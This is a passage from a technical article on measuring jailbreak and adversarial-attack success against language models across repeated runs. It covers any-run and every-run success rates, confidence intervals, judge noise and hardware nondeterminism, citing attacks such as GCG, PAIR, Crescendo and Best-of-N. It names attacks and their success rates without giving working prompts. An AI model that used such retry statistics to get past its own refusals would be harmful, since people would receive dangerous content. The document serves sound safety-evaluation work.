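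| Runs per item | Fixed attack | Mixed attack | Even attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% to 30% | 30% to 30% | 30% to 30% |
| 3 | 30% to 30% | 22.5% to 37.5% | 2.7% to 65.7% |
| 10 | 30% to 30% | 20% to 40% | 0.0006% to 97% |

As the number of runs grows, the every-run rate approaches the share of items on which the attack always succeeds, and the any-run rate approaches the share on which it can succeed. The mixed attack's bounds therefore level off at 20% and 40%.

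The fixed and even attacks are the extremes. For any attack with an average success rate of A, the expected rates satisfy

Aᵏ ≤ every-run rate ≤ A ≤ any-run rate ≤ 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

The rates reach the outer limits only when all items have the same success probability. Differences between items pull both rates toward A, so an any-run rate far below its limit suggests that some items are much easier than others. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent 100 harmful requests up to 1,000 times each to four small open models, with no attack applied. On Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7, 12% of requests succeeded with a single reply. If all the requests had been equally easy, ten replies each would have raised the any-run rate to 72%, but it reached only 31%.

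### Why dividing by the mean adds little

With three runs, an item's half-range is 0.5 if the verdicts disagree and 0 if they agree. They disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), so if all items are alike,

expected absolute error bound = 1.5 × p × (1 − p)

relative error bound ≈ 1.5 × (1 − p)

When an attack either succeeds or fails, the relative error bound depends only on the success rate, so it adds no new information. The bound is about 149% for an attack that works 1% of the time, 75% for one that works half the time and 1.5% for one that works 99% of the time. Dividing by the mean makes long and short replies comparable, but success rates don't need this because they already share a scale from 0% to 100%.

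The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. An attack that works 90% of the time on every item has an expected absolute bound of 13.5 percentage points, and dividing by 90% gives a ratio of 15%. A defender who counts the failures in the same replies gets the same 13.5 points, but dividing by 10% gives 135%.

A more useful scale is the share of the total variance that comes from rerunning the same items. For verdicts, the total variance is A(1 − A) and the within-item part is the average of p(1 − p). With three runs per item, a tester can estimate the share from the two bounds:

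within-item share ≈ (any-run rate − every-run rate) / (3 × A × (1 − A))

This gives 0% for the fixed attack, 24% for the mixed attack and 100% for the even attack. Swapping successes and failures doesn't change the result.

A study should also show the distribution of success rates across items, because no single number shows how many items always, sometimes or never work. The table gives the expected number of items, out of 100, for each range of successes in ten runs.

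| Successes in ten runs | Fixed attack | Mixed attack | Even attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | 3 |
| 1–3 | 0 | 3 | 62 |
| 4–6 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| 7–9 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Part of the scatter in such a table is due to chance. All items in the even attack have the same success probability, yet their counts mostly range from one to five. Only a wider scatter is evidence that the items differ.

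### An early resampling test

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in real data in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took text prompts that had drawn a harmful reply once and sent each one 100 more times, using six commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, the prompts tended to either work nearly every time or fail nearly every time, as in the fixed attack. At temperature 1, more of them had success rates in between.

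The paper reports inconsistent averages. The six rates in its table average 28.6% at temperature 1 and 32.8% at temperature 0, but the table's caption gives 32% and 47%, and the main text gives 30% for temperature 1. Weighting each model by its number of successful prompts would explain the 30%, but it gives about 34% at temperature 0 rather than 47%, because four of the six models were below 29% at that temperature. The table therefore supports a gain of about four points from the lower temperature, rather than the 15 points implied by the caption.

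Even at the higher figures, most repeat attempts failed. This is partly a selection effect. Hughes and colleagues had tried up to 10,000 variants of each request and kept the ones that worked. With that many attempts, some prompts that rarely work will succeed once by luck.

### Intervals for one item and for a whole test

The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for small numbers of verdicts. If all three runs succeed, it has zero width and implies that the attack is certain to work. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for yes-or-no data, avoids this:

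(p̂ + z²/(2k) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²))) / (1 + z²/k)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate in k runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Successes | Runs | 95% interval for the item's success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0% to 56% |
| 3 | 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 30 | 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% to 3.7% |

A prompt that succeeds in all three runs may still succeed less than half the time. Three failures are equally weak evidence that a prompt is harmless. Ruling out a success probability of 1% or more, with 95% confidence, takes 299 failures in a row.

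*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied this binomial model to about 90 safety and security prompts on four models. The method, APST, counts a reply as a failure if it is harmful, does not refuse when it should, or is gibberish. The main test used 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure probability settled after about 20 to 50 runs. That is enough for frequent failures, but a prompt with a 1% failure probability will produce no failures in 50 runs about 60% of the time. Broadwater also warns that runs may be correlated, for example through shared server conditions, which would make intervals that assume independence too narrow.

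As with reply lengths, the uncertainty of a whole test's ASR must be calculated from item averages, not from individual runs. With 100 items and ten runs each, the 95% interval is 30% ± 9 points for the fixed attack and 30% ± 3 points for the even attack. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent would wrongly give ± 3 points for the fixed attack too.

For an any-run or every-run rate, each item counts as a single 1 or 0, so the Wilson formula applies again, with the number of items in place of k. For example, if the any-run rate is 97 items out of 100, the interval is 92% to 99%. For average failure rates, Broadwater instead used a bootstrap that resampled whole prompts.

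Like half-ranges, these rates depend on the number of runs, but a ten-run study can calculate what three runs would have given on average. If an item succeeded in s of n runs, the estimates for a smaller number k are

any-run success = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

every-run success = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Three successes in ten runs give 70.8% and 0.8% for k = 3. Averaging these values over the items gives the comparable rates. Going the other way is unreliable, because three failures cannot distinguish an item that never works from one that works 2% of the time, and the second kind has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 runs.

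### Why success can rise when the average does not

In the Llama 2 experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the single-run ASR stayed nearly flat at most temperatures, but the any-run rate over 49 replies rose with temperature. Small increases in success probabilities near zero explain the difference. If a request's success probability rises from zero to 2%, its chance of succeeding at least once in 49 runs rises from zero to 63%. If another request's probability falls from 90% to 50%, it is still almost certain to succeed at least once. Such changes can cancel out in the single-run ASR, which is an average over requests, while still raising the any-run rate.

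Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern on newer models with unattacked requests.

| Model | Temperature | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

The higher temperature made no difference with one run, but added 6 and 10 points with 1,000 runs. For the two models with extra safety training, the 1,000-run rate rose from 9% to 13% on one and stayed at 9% on the other. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 1,000-run rate peaked near temperature 1, then fell sharply as the replies became incoherent.

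### How the number of attempts changes comparisons

Studies sometimes compare an any-run rate for one attack with a single-run rate for another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method, with 392 replies per request, and 31% for a rival method, GCG, with one reply per request. These figures do not show which attack is stronger, because a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

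The same argument applies to unattacked baselines. Another study had tested 17 jailbreaks (attacks meant to get past a model's refusals) with about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The baseline, which used unaltered requests and one reply to each, scored 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, the any-run ASR was 83%. Their judge was not identical to the original one, and they argue that many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

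Changing how many replies each attack can use can reverse their ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests to Vicuna-7B with one reply per request, while an attack based on rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

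Beyer and colleagues report that, with one reply per request, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, Gemma's rate was higher, at 73% compared with 65% for Llama. The researchers attribute this reversal to rare but severe replies from Gemma. But each rate is based on only 100 requests. If the two models' results are treated as separate samples, the 95% intervals for both differences are about ± 12 to 13 points. Both intervals include zero, so the reversal could be chance.

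### One hundred replies to the same request

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, unchanged, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. None of these requests had succeeded in the main benchmark, which used a single reply. The any-run ASR after 100 replies depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Any-run ASR |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
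| Qwen3 model scoring the content | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and it accepted some incoherent replies. An any-run rate is especially sensitive to such errors because one false success among 100 replies is enough to change an item's result. When Beyer and colleagues checked cases where the judge had marked a single reply out of many as harmful, human graders confirmed only 54% of those verdicts.

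The 50% figure is more credible than the 100%, partly because it is close to the manual estimate, but it is still rough. With 50 requests, its 95% interval runs from 37% to 63%, before allowing for judge errors. A separate scoring model helped select replies for evaluation, and if it left out a reply that the Qwen3 judge would have accepted, the 50% figure is too low. The researchers did not repeat the experiment.

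You also can't tell from an any-run rate of 50% how often each request works. If all 50 requests were equally easy, a success probability of 0.7% per reply would produce that rate. It could also come from half the requests working a few percent of the time and the rest never working. If someone sent each request 1,000 times instead of 100, the any-run rate would approach 100% in the first case and stay at 50% in the second.

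### Which rate suits which threat?

For an attacker who can retry, the relevant figure is the any-run rate at the number of attempts they can make. If a provider blocks an account after five suspicious requests, the rate for k = 5 is more useful than the rate for k = 100. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends plotting success against the number of attempts, so readers can choose the limit that fits their system. The attacker also has to recognize a successful reply, and someone seeking accurate instructions on an unfamiliar subject may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

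The single-run ASR gives the average chance of success for an attacker with only one attempt, such as someone who hides instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read once. Neither bound gives this average, but the every-run rate shows how many of the tested prompts were consistent enough to rely on. Even so, three successes in three runs are compatible with a success probability as low as 44%.

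The every-run formula also applies when one failure ruins the attack, for example when a prompt has to work at each of ten steps in a task. If the prompt has a 90% chance of working at each step and the outcomes are independent, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time.

A defender who wants a model to refuse every time should look at the any-run rate of attack success, because subtracting it from 100% gives the share of items on which the attack never worked. Broadwater found that, for all four models, a smaller share of prompts had no failures with repeated sampling than with three runs. A drop is expected because extra runs can only add failures, but its size shows how many prompts only appeared safe in the shorter test.

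An operator planning for a large volume of requests needs the average failure rate instead. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives the expected number of incidents. In Broadwater's tests at temperature 0, 5.4% of replies from Gemma 3N E4B and 1.3% of replies from GPT-OSS-20B were harmful. At those rates, 100,000 similar requests would produce about 5,400 and 1,300 harmful replies. If every failure to refuse also counts as an incident, the figures rise to about 19,500 and 1,700.

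## How much variation comes from the judge, the hardware or the attack search?

Random sampling by the attacked model is only one reason why repeated attack results differ. In Broadwater's tests at temperature 0, where a model does no sampling, extra runs exposed failures that three runs had missed. The hardware can compute slightly different token scores each time, the judge can sample its verdict, and a new search can find different attack prompts. To measure one source of variation, a tester repeats that step and holds the others fixed.

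| Source | Hold fixed | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's sampling | Attack prompt, settings and a judge that always labels the same text the same way | The reply, with a new seed |
| Computation | Attack prompt and judge, with the victim at temperature zero | The reply, under normal server load |
| Judge's sampling | The saved reply | The verdict |
| Attack search | Requests, code, search budget and settings | The whole search, with a new seed |

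### A nested design

A nested test runs several searches, takes several items from each, generates several replies to each item and collects several verdicts on each reply. The invented test below has two searches, and each cell shows how many of four verdicts were "harmful".

| Search | Item | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| 1 | B | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% |
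| 2 | C | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 2 | D | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% |

Items B and C have the same success rate for different reasons. The victim complied with B once and refused once, and the judge's verdicts on each reply all agreed. For C, the judge's verdicts were split on both replies. One verdict per reply could not have shown this difference. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a test's noise can't be calculated from its own results if it scores everything only once.

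The total variance of these 32 verdicts is 0.25. Differences between searches, between items within a search, between replies to an item and between verdicts on a reply each contribute a quarter of it. With so few repeats, chance variation among items, replies and verdicts could explain much of the apparent difference between the searches.

If s searches produce n items each, with g replies per item and v verdicts per reply, the variance of the average success rate is

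σ_S² / s + σ_I² / (s × n) + σ_G² / (s × n × g) + σ_J² / (s × n × g × v)

where the four σ² terms are the variances between searches, items, replies and verdicts. Suppose they are 0.01, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04.

| Searches | Items per search | Replies per item | Verdicts per reply | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 1 | 200 | 11.4 points |
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 10 | 2,000 | 11.3 points |
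| 1 | 50 | 40 | 1 | 2,000 | 11.2 points |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 250 | 5.4 points |

Collecting ten times as many replies or verdicts barely reduces the standard error, while running five searches halves it, even though searches account for only 4% of the total variance. The formula assumes that each search uses new requests. If all five used the same 50 requests, and the items differed only because some requests were harder, the standard error would be 7.0 points.

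Attack searches can take a lot of computation. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that GCG's default settings require 256,000 forward passes through the model for one prompt. They also found that minor choices, such as the chat template and the number format, moved GCG's ASR on Llama 3.1 8B between 71% and 85%, so the code has to stay fixed.

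### Different verdicts on the same reply

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a simple way to isolate judge noise. He sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack added, to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1.0, labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 643 of the requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for only one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 requests, 9 of which got mixed labels. Qwen had 81 requests with mixed labels at that temperature, so the judge alone caused at least 9 of these cases. The real number is probably higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would have given mixed labels for about 51 of the 876 even if Qwen's five replies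 to each request had been identical.

Other judges are less consistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on a chatbot benchmark gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

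A consistent judge can still be wrong. Keyword matching, for example, always gives the same verdict on the same text because it involves no sampling. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks that translated requests into less common languages had an average ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a Qwen3 judge. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the replies, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

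Repeating a biased judge's verdicts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found for essay scoring. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues had five language models score chatbot replies. With one reply per question and a single judge, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance of a model's average score. Adding questions or replies can't reduce this part, because a strict judge is strict on all of them. Rotating the five judges across the replies canceled their average differences without extra verdicts, though a bias that all five shared would remain.

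Judge bias can also change the ranking of attacks. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues compared two widely used safety judges on about 5.3 million replies and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges against 6,442 human-verified labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average under attack.

### The Great Pretender

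In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how judge noise, temperature and the search seed affect ASR. They tested four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each search with five seeds and used two judges, the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3.

Their metric, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), counts a prompt as a success only if the judge returns k harmful verdicts in a row:

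CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise, and ASR(k) is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1.

| Change | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|
| Verdicts required, from 1 to 10 | Falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Judge temperature, from 0 to 1.0 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Victim temperature, from 0 to 1.0 | Changes by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Search seed | Varies by up to 20 points in most cases and 50 in one |
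| Verdicts required during the search, from 1 to 10 | Rises by 12 to 30 points |

If verdicts vary, an attack success rate (ASR) that counts only replies judged harmful all k times will fall as k grows. PAIR's ASR fell from 96% with one verdict to 80% with ten. If every reply had the same 96% chance of a harmful verdict, only 66% would have been judged harmful all ten times, so most of the disagreement must come from a minority of borderline replies.

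When the judge's temperature was zero, ASR(10) equaled ASR(1) in every configuration. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the judge's sampling causes the whole decline in ASR as k grows. Their result also suggests that the judge scored the same reply k times. If the victim had written a new reply for each verdict, some replies would probably have been refusals, and ASR would have fallen with k even under a deterministic judge. CAS, as tested, therefore seems to measure the judge's consistency. It can't support the paper's opening claim that a prompt may work in only five of ten attempts, because testing that claim requires new replies.

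The ten-verdict figure is lower because it applies a stricter standard, although the paper treats it as a correction of an inflated single-verdict figure. If the judge labels a harmful reply correctly 90% of the time, that reply has only a 35% chance of being labeled harmful ten times in a row. A majority vote would almost always count it as harmful.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts during the search raises the final ASR because the search discards borderline prompts and continues. Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 candidates per request, so the stricter search may also have used many more attempts. If the same judge scores the final test, any reply it consistently mislabels as harmful will pass both stages.

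#### Does a warmer judge raise or lower ASR?

According to the paper's introduction, raising the judge's temperature inflates the single-verdict attack success rate by up to 54 points. But the results section describes a 54-point fall for Crescendo, from 86% to 32%, with ten verdicts.

If a reply must be judged harmful ten times in a row to count as a success, the softmax formula predicts that the ASR will fall as the judge's temperature rises. For example, if the judge's score for "harmful" is 2 higher than its score for "safe", it always calls the reply harmful at temperature zero. At 0.5, the chance of one harmful verdict is 98% and the chance of ten in a row is 83%. At 1.0, these chances are 88% and 28%. With a single verdict, the overall ASR could move either way, because a higher temperature also makes the judge call some replies harmful that it would otherwise call safe.

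#### Ten prompts or 1,000?

The paper's results section mentions a set of ten prompts, but its appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts and five seeds. Ten prompts is more plausible because almost all the figures in the paper are multiples of two. Five searches on each of ten prompts would give 50 results, so each result would count for two percentage points.

With 50 results, an attack success rate of 80% has a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. With 5,000 results, the interval is about ±1 point. The interval for 50 results should be even wider, because the calculation counts five searches on the same prompt as five independent prompts.

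The 50-point difference between seeds, which occurred for Best-of-N with the larger judge, is weak evidence that this attack is unusually sensitive to the seed. If every search had a 50% chance of succeeding on each of ten prompts, the best and worst of five seeds would still differ by at least 50 points about a quarter of the time. The smaller differences for the other attacks are equally weak evidence that the seed doesn't matter for them.

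### Can a study leave out the victim's temperature?

Monteuuis and colleagues say studies need not report the victim model's temperature, because varying it never changed the ranking of the attacks. But in the same paper they criticize other studies for leaving it out, because results then can't be compared.

Ten prompts are too few to support the advice. The test also measured changes in the average, which can stay the same while the success probabilities of individual prompts spread out. This happened for Llama 2 in the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. Judging one reply repeatedly can't detect that spread.

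Larsen's results show how much repeatability can depend on temperature. The table gives the share of requests that received more than one label across five seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

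These figures include judge noise, and the requests were not attack prompts. But the increase is large enough that an any-run or every-run rate means little without the victim model's sampling temperature.

Even the average can depend on temperature, and the effect differs between models. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model completed the most tasks at temperatures of about 0.85 to 1.0, and another at 0.55. The researchers suggest that the second model was less sensitive to temperature because of its top-p setting and its top-k setting, which caps the number of candidate tokens.

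### Why replies differ at temperature zero

*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the temperature-zero study described earlier, reports accuracy differences of up to 15% between runs and a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half the college mathematics questions, and its full text was never the same in all ten. Llama 3 8B gave the same answer for 22% of the questions. When Atıl and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. They suspect that the variation comes from the way hosted services process many users' requests together.

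The outputs of newer hosted models vary too. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

The variation begins when computers round numbers to a limited precision, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves 1.0, because each is too small to round the total up.

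Servers process requests in batches to save time, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. The batch can determine which kernel (a small program for one operation on a graphics processor) the server uses and how it groups additions. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, other users' tokens can also affect which subnetworks process a given token.

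When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. In one example from Yuan's team, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running the same questions at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The table gives the per-question standard deviation of reply length, in tokens, averaged over the 2024 AIME exam. FP16 and FP32 are more precise number formats than BF16.

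| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, whose long replies have many chances to diverge. They also had a much higher token cap (32,768, compared with 2,048 for the others). The first model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points in BF16. An output-length attack on such a model could therefore have a large half-range even without sampling. Yuan's team deliberately changed the hardware and batch size, though, so repeated runs on one stable system would probably vary less.

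### Making the computation repeatable

Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores a model's weights in 16 bits but does the calculations in FP32. This makes rounding errors much smaller, so they rarely change the chosen token.

Another approach is to make each reply independent of the rest of its batch. This helps because, according to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), modern models generating text rarely use operations that can add numbers in a different order when nothing else has changed, whereas batches change all the time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, introduced batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

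These kernels can be slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling eleven requests, and making just one of them deterministic cut its total output by 56%. Later systems aim to reduce this cost:

- *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that each stage has a repeatable shape, which allows it to keep many of the faster kernels.
- *Detent* (2026) controls the information that determines which kernel the server uses, and reports nearly normal speed.
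- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's technical report, describes batch-invariant kernels with negligible overhead during text generation.

Repeatable computation makes it easier to isolate the other sources of variation, but it does not show that an attack is reliable. If two tokens are nearly tied, a deterministic system will pick the same one every time, and a slightly different system may always pick the other. A tester still needs to repeat the attack with new seeds to find out how often it works under ordinary sampling.

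### When a hosted model changes without notice

A provider can update a hosted model, change its numerical precision or add a safety filter without changing the model's name. Replies from before and after such a change come from different settings. If a tester runs one attack in March and another in April, a filter added in between could make the second attack look weaker.

Customers can't easily check what a provider is running. *DiFR* explains that with deterministic computation on fixed hardware, a verifier could rerun the model once and look for an exact match. In practice, providers use different processors and software, so even an honest provider's output may not match. The check also requires a copy of the model, which customers of closed services don't have.

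Testers can reduce this problem by alternating between two attacks within the same session, so that any change affects both. They can also repeat a small set of control prompts in every session. If the results for these prompts shift by more than their usual run-to-run variation, testers should not combine results from those sessions.

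## What should a report of repeated attack runs contain?

Readers need the result of every run so they can recalculate the averages and bounds. They also need the share of runs that hit the cap, an interval that reflects the number of items, the settings, and an explanation of how the tester chose the prompts and the number of runs. A tester can publish token counts and verdicts for each run without releasing the attack prompts.

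### A complete example

This example uses invented data. A tester applies two output-length attacks, F and G, to the same four questions and runs each resulting prompt five times under a 32,000-token cap. Item F1 is attack F's prompt for question 1, and so on.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (always capped) | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
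| F2 | 6,300 | 12,100 | 8,700 | 7,200 | 8,200 |
| F3 | 17,900 | 10,100 | 14,600 | 15,200 | 12,200 |
| F4 (always refused) | 90 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 110 |
| G1 | 19,400 | 25,600 | 21,800 | 17,600 | 23,600 |
| G2 | 11,200 | 8,800 | 13,000 | 10,100 | 11,900 |
| G3 | 15,500 | 12,700 | 10,300 | 14,100 | 12,400 |
| G4 | 9,700 | 13,100 | 11,500 | 10,900 | 9,800 |

The next step is to summarize each item.

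| Item | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Half-range | Half-range ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 0 | 0.0% |
| F2 | 6,300 | 12,100 | 8,500 | 2,900 | 34.1% |
| F3 | 10,100 | 17,900 | 14,000 | 3,900 | 27.9% |
| F4 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20.0% |
| G1 | 17,600 | 25,600 | 21,600 | 4,000 | 18.5% |
| G2 | 8,800 | 13,000 | 11,000 | 2,100 | 19.1% |
| G3 | 10,300 | 15,500 | 13,000 | 2,600 | 20.0% |
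| G4 | 9,700 | 13,100 | 11,000 | 1,700 | 15.5% |

Averaging over the four items gives the results for each attack.

| Measure | Attack F | Attack G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 13,650 | 14,150 |
| Mean of the item minima | 12,120 | 11,600 |
| Mean of the item maxima | 15,530 | 16,800 |
| Absolute error bound | 1,705 | 2,600 |
| Relative error bound | 12.5% | 18.4% |
| Cap-hit share | 25% | 0% |
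| 95% interval over items, mean length | −7,800 to 35,100 | 6,100 to 22,200 |
| 95% interval over items, relative error bound | 0% to 34% | 17% to 20% |

The interval for the mean length is calculated from the four item means and extends 3.18 standard errors on each side. For F, it includes negative lengths and lengths above the cap, so we can learn almost nothing from these four prompts about how long replies to other F prompts would be.

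The interval for the relative error bound comes from redrawing whole items. About a third of the redraws leave out F1, and F's bound then jumps to around 30%. G's interval looks precise only because its four items happen to have similar percentages. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, items) for standard errors that allow for repeated measurements. With fewer clusters, these standard errors tend to be too small.

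A paper could honestly print this:

> Over five runs of each prompt, with replies capped at 32,000 tokens, replies to attack F averaged 13,650 tokens and replies to attack G averaged 14,150. The relative error bounds (mean half-range ÷ mean length) were 12.5% for F and 18.4% for G. One of F's four prompts reached the cap in every run, giving F a cap-hit share of 25% against 0% for G, and the model refused another of F's prompts every time. On the two questions without capped or refused replies, F's bound was 30.2% and G's was 19.6%, but four prompts per attack are too few to show which attack is steadier in general.

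F is the less steady attack on the questions where the cap played no part. Without the cap-hit share and the comparison that follows from it, a reader would conclude that F is steadier, because F1 supplies 59% of F's tokens but adds nothing to the total half-range, which lowers the ratio.

Rerunning F1 with a higher cap would help settle the matter, because F's printed relative error bound of 12.5% is compatible with two different outcomes. If F1's five replies ended after 34,000, 39,000, 48,000, 58,000 and 71,000 tokens, the bound would rise to 34.9%. If the model was stuck in a loop and reached a new cap of 128,000 tokens every time, the bound would fall to 4.5%.

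Other choices can change the ranking too. Averaging the item percentages from the same data gives 20.5% for F and 18.3% for G, which makes G the steadier attack. Leaving out the refused item raises F's mean length to 18,167 tokens and makes F look stronger than G.

### Settings that another team needs

| Setting | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and test dates | A hosted model can change without a change of name |
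| System prompt, chat template and safety filters | Each can change how often the model refuses |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k and reasoning effort | They affect both the length of replies and their spread |
| Token cap and any separate reasoning limit | They set the longest length a run can record |
| Runs per item | Ranges and any-run rates grow with it |
| Seeds | They reveal reused draws and help others repeat a run |
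| Order of averaging | It can change both the percentage and the ranking |
| Treatment of refusals | Dropping them makes an attack look stronger |
| Treatment of errors and retries | A failed request is not a short reply |
| Judge model, version, instructions and temperature | Another judge may label the same reply differently |
| Hardware, number format and serving software, if known | Rounding can change a reply even without sampling |

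A single technical error can distort the results of a small test. If the first run of G1 had timed out and the software had recorded zero tokens, G's relative error bound would have risen from 18.4% to 36.4%. A tester should repeat any run that times out and report how many did. But if long replies are more likely to time out, replacing them would bias the average downward.

A report should state the number of runs even when the temperature is zero. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) generated three programs at temperature zero for each of 324 combinations of model and coding task. The three programs received different verdicts for only two combinations. This is good evidence of stability in this setting, and the team could provide it only because they had repeated the runs.

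For verdicts, the judge's settings are not enough, because a judge's error rate can depend on whose replies it reads. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

expected ASR = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly, but its errors are mostly missed successes on one model and mostly failures counted as successes on the other. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, and the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

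### Choosing the number of runs on a limited budget

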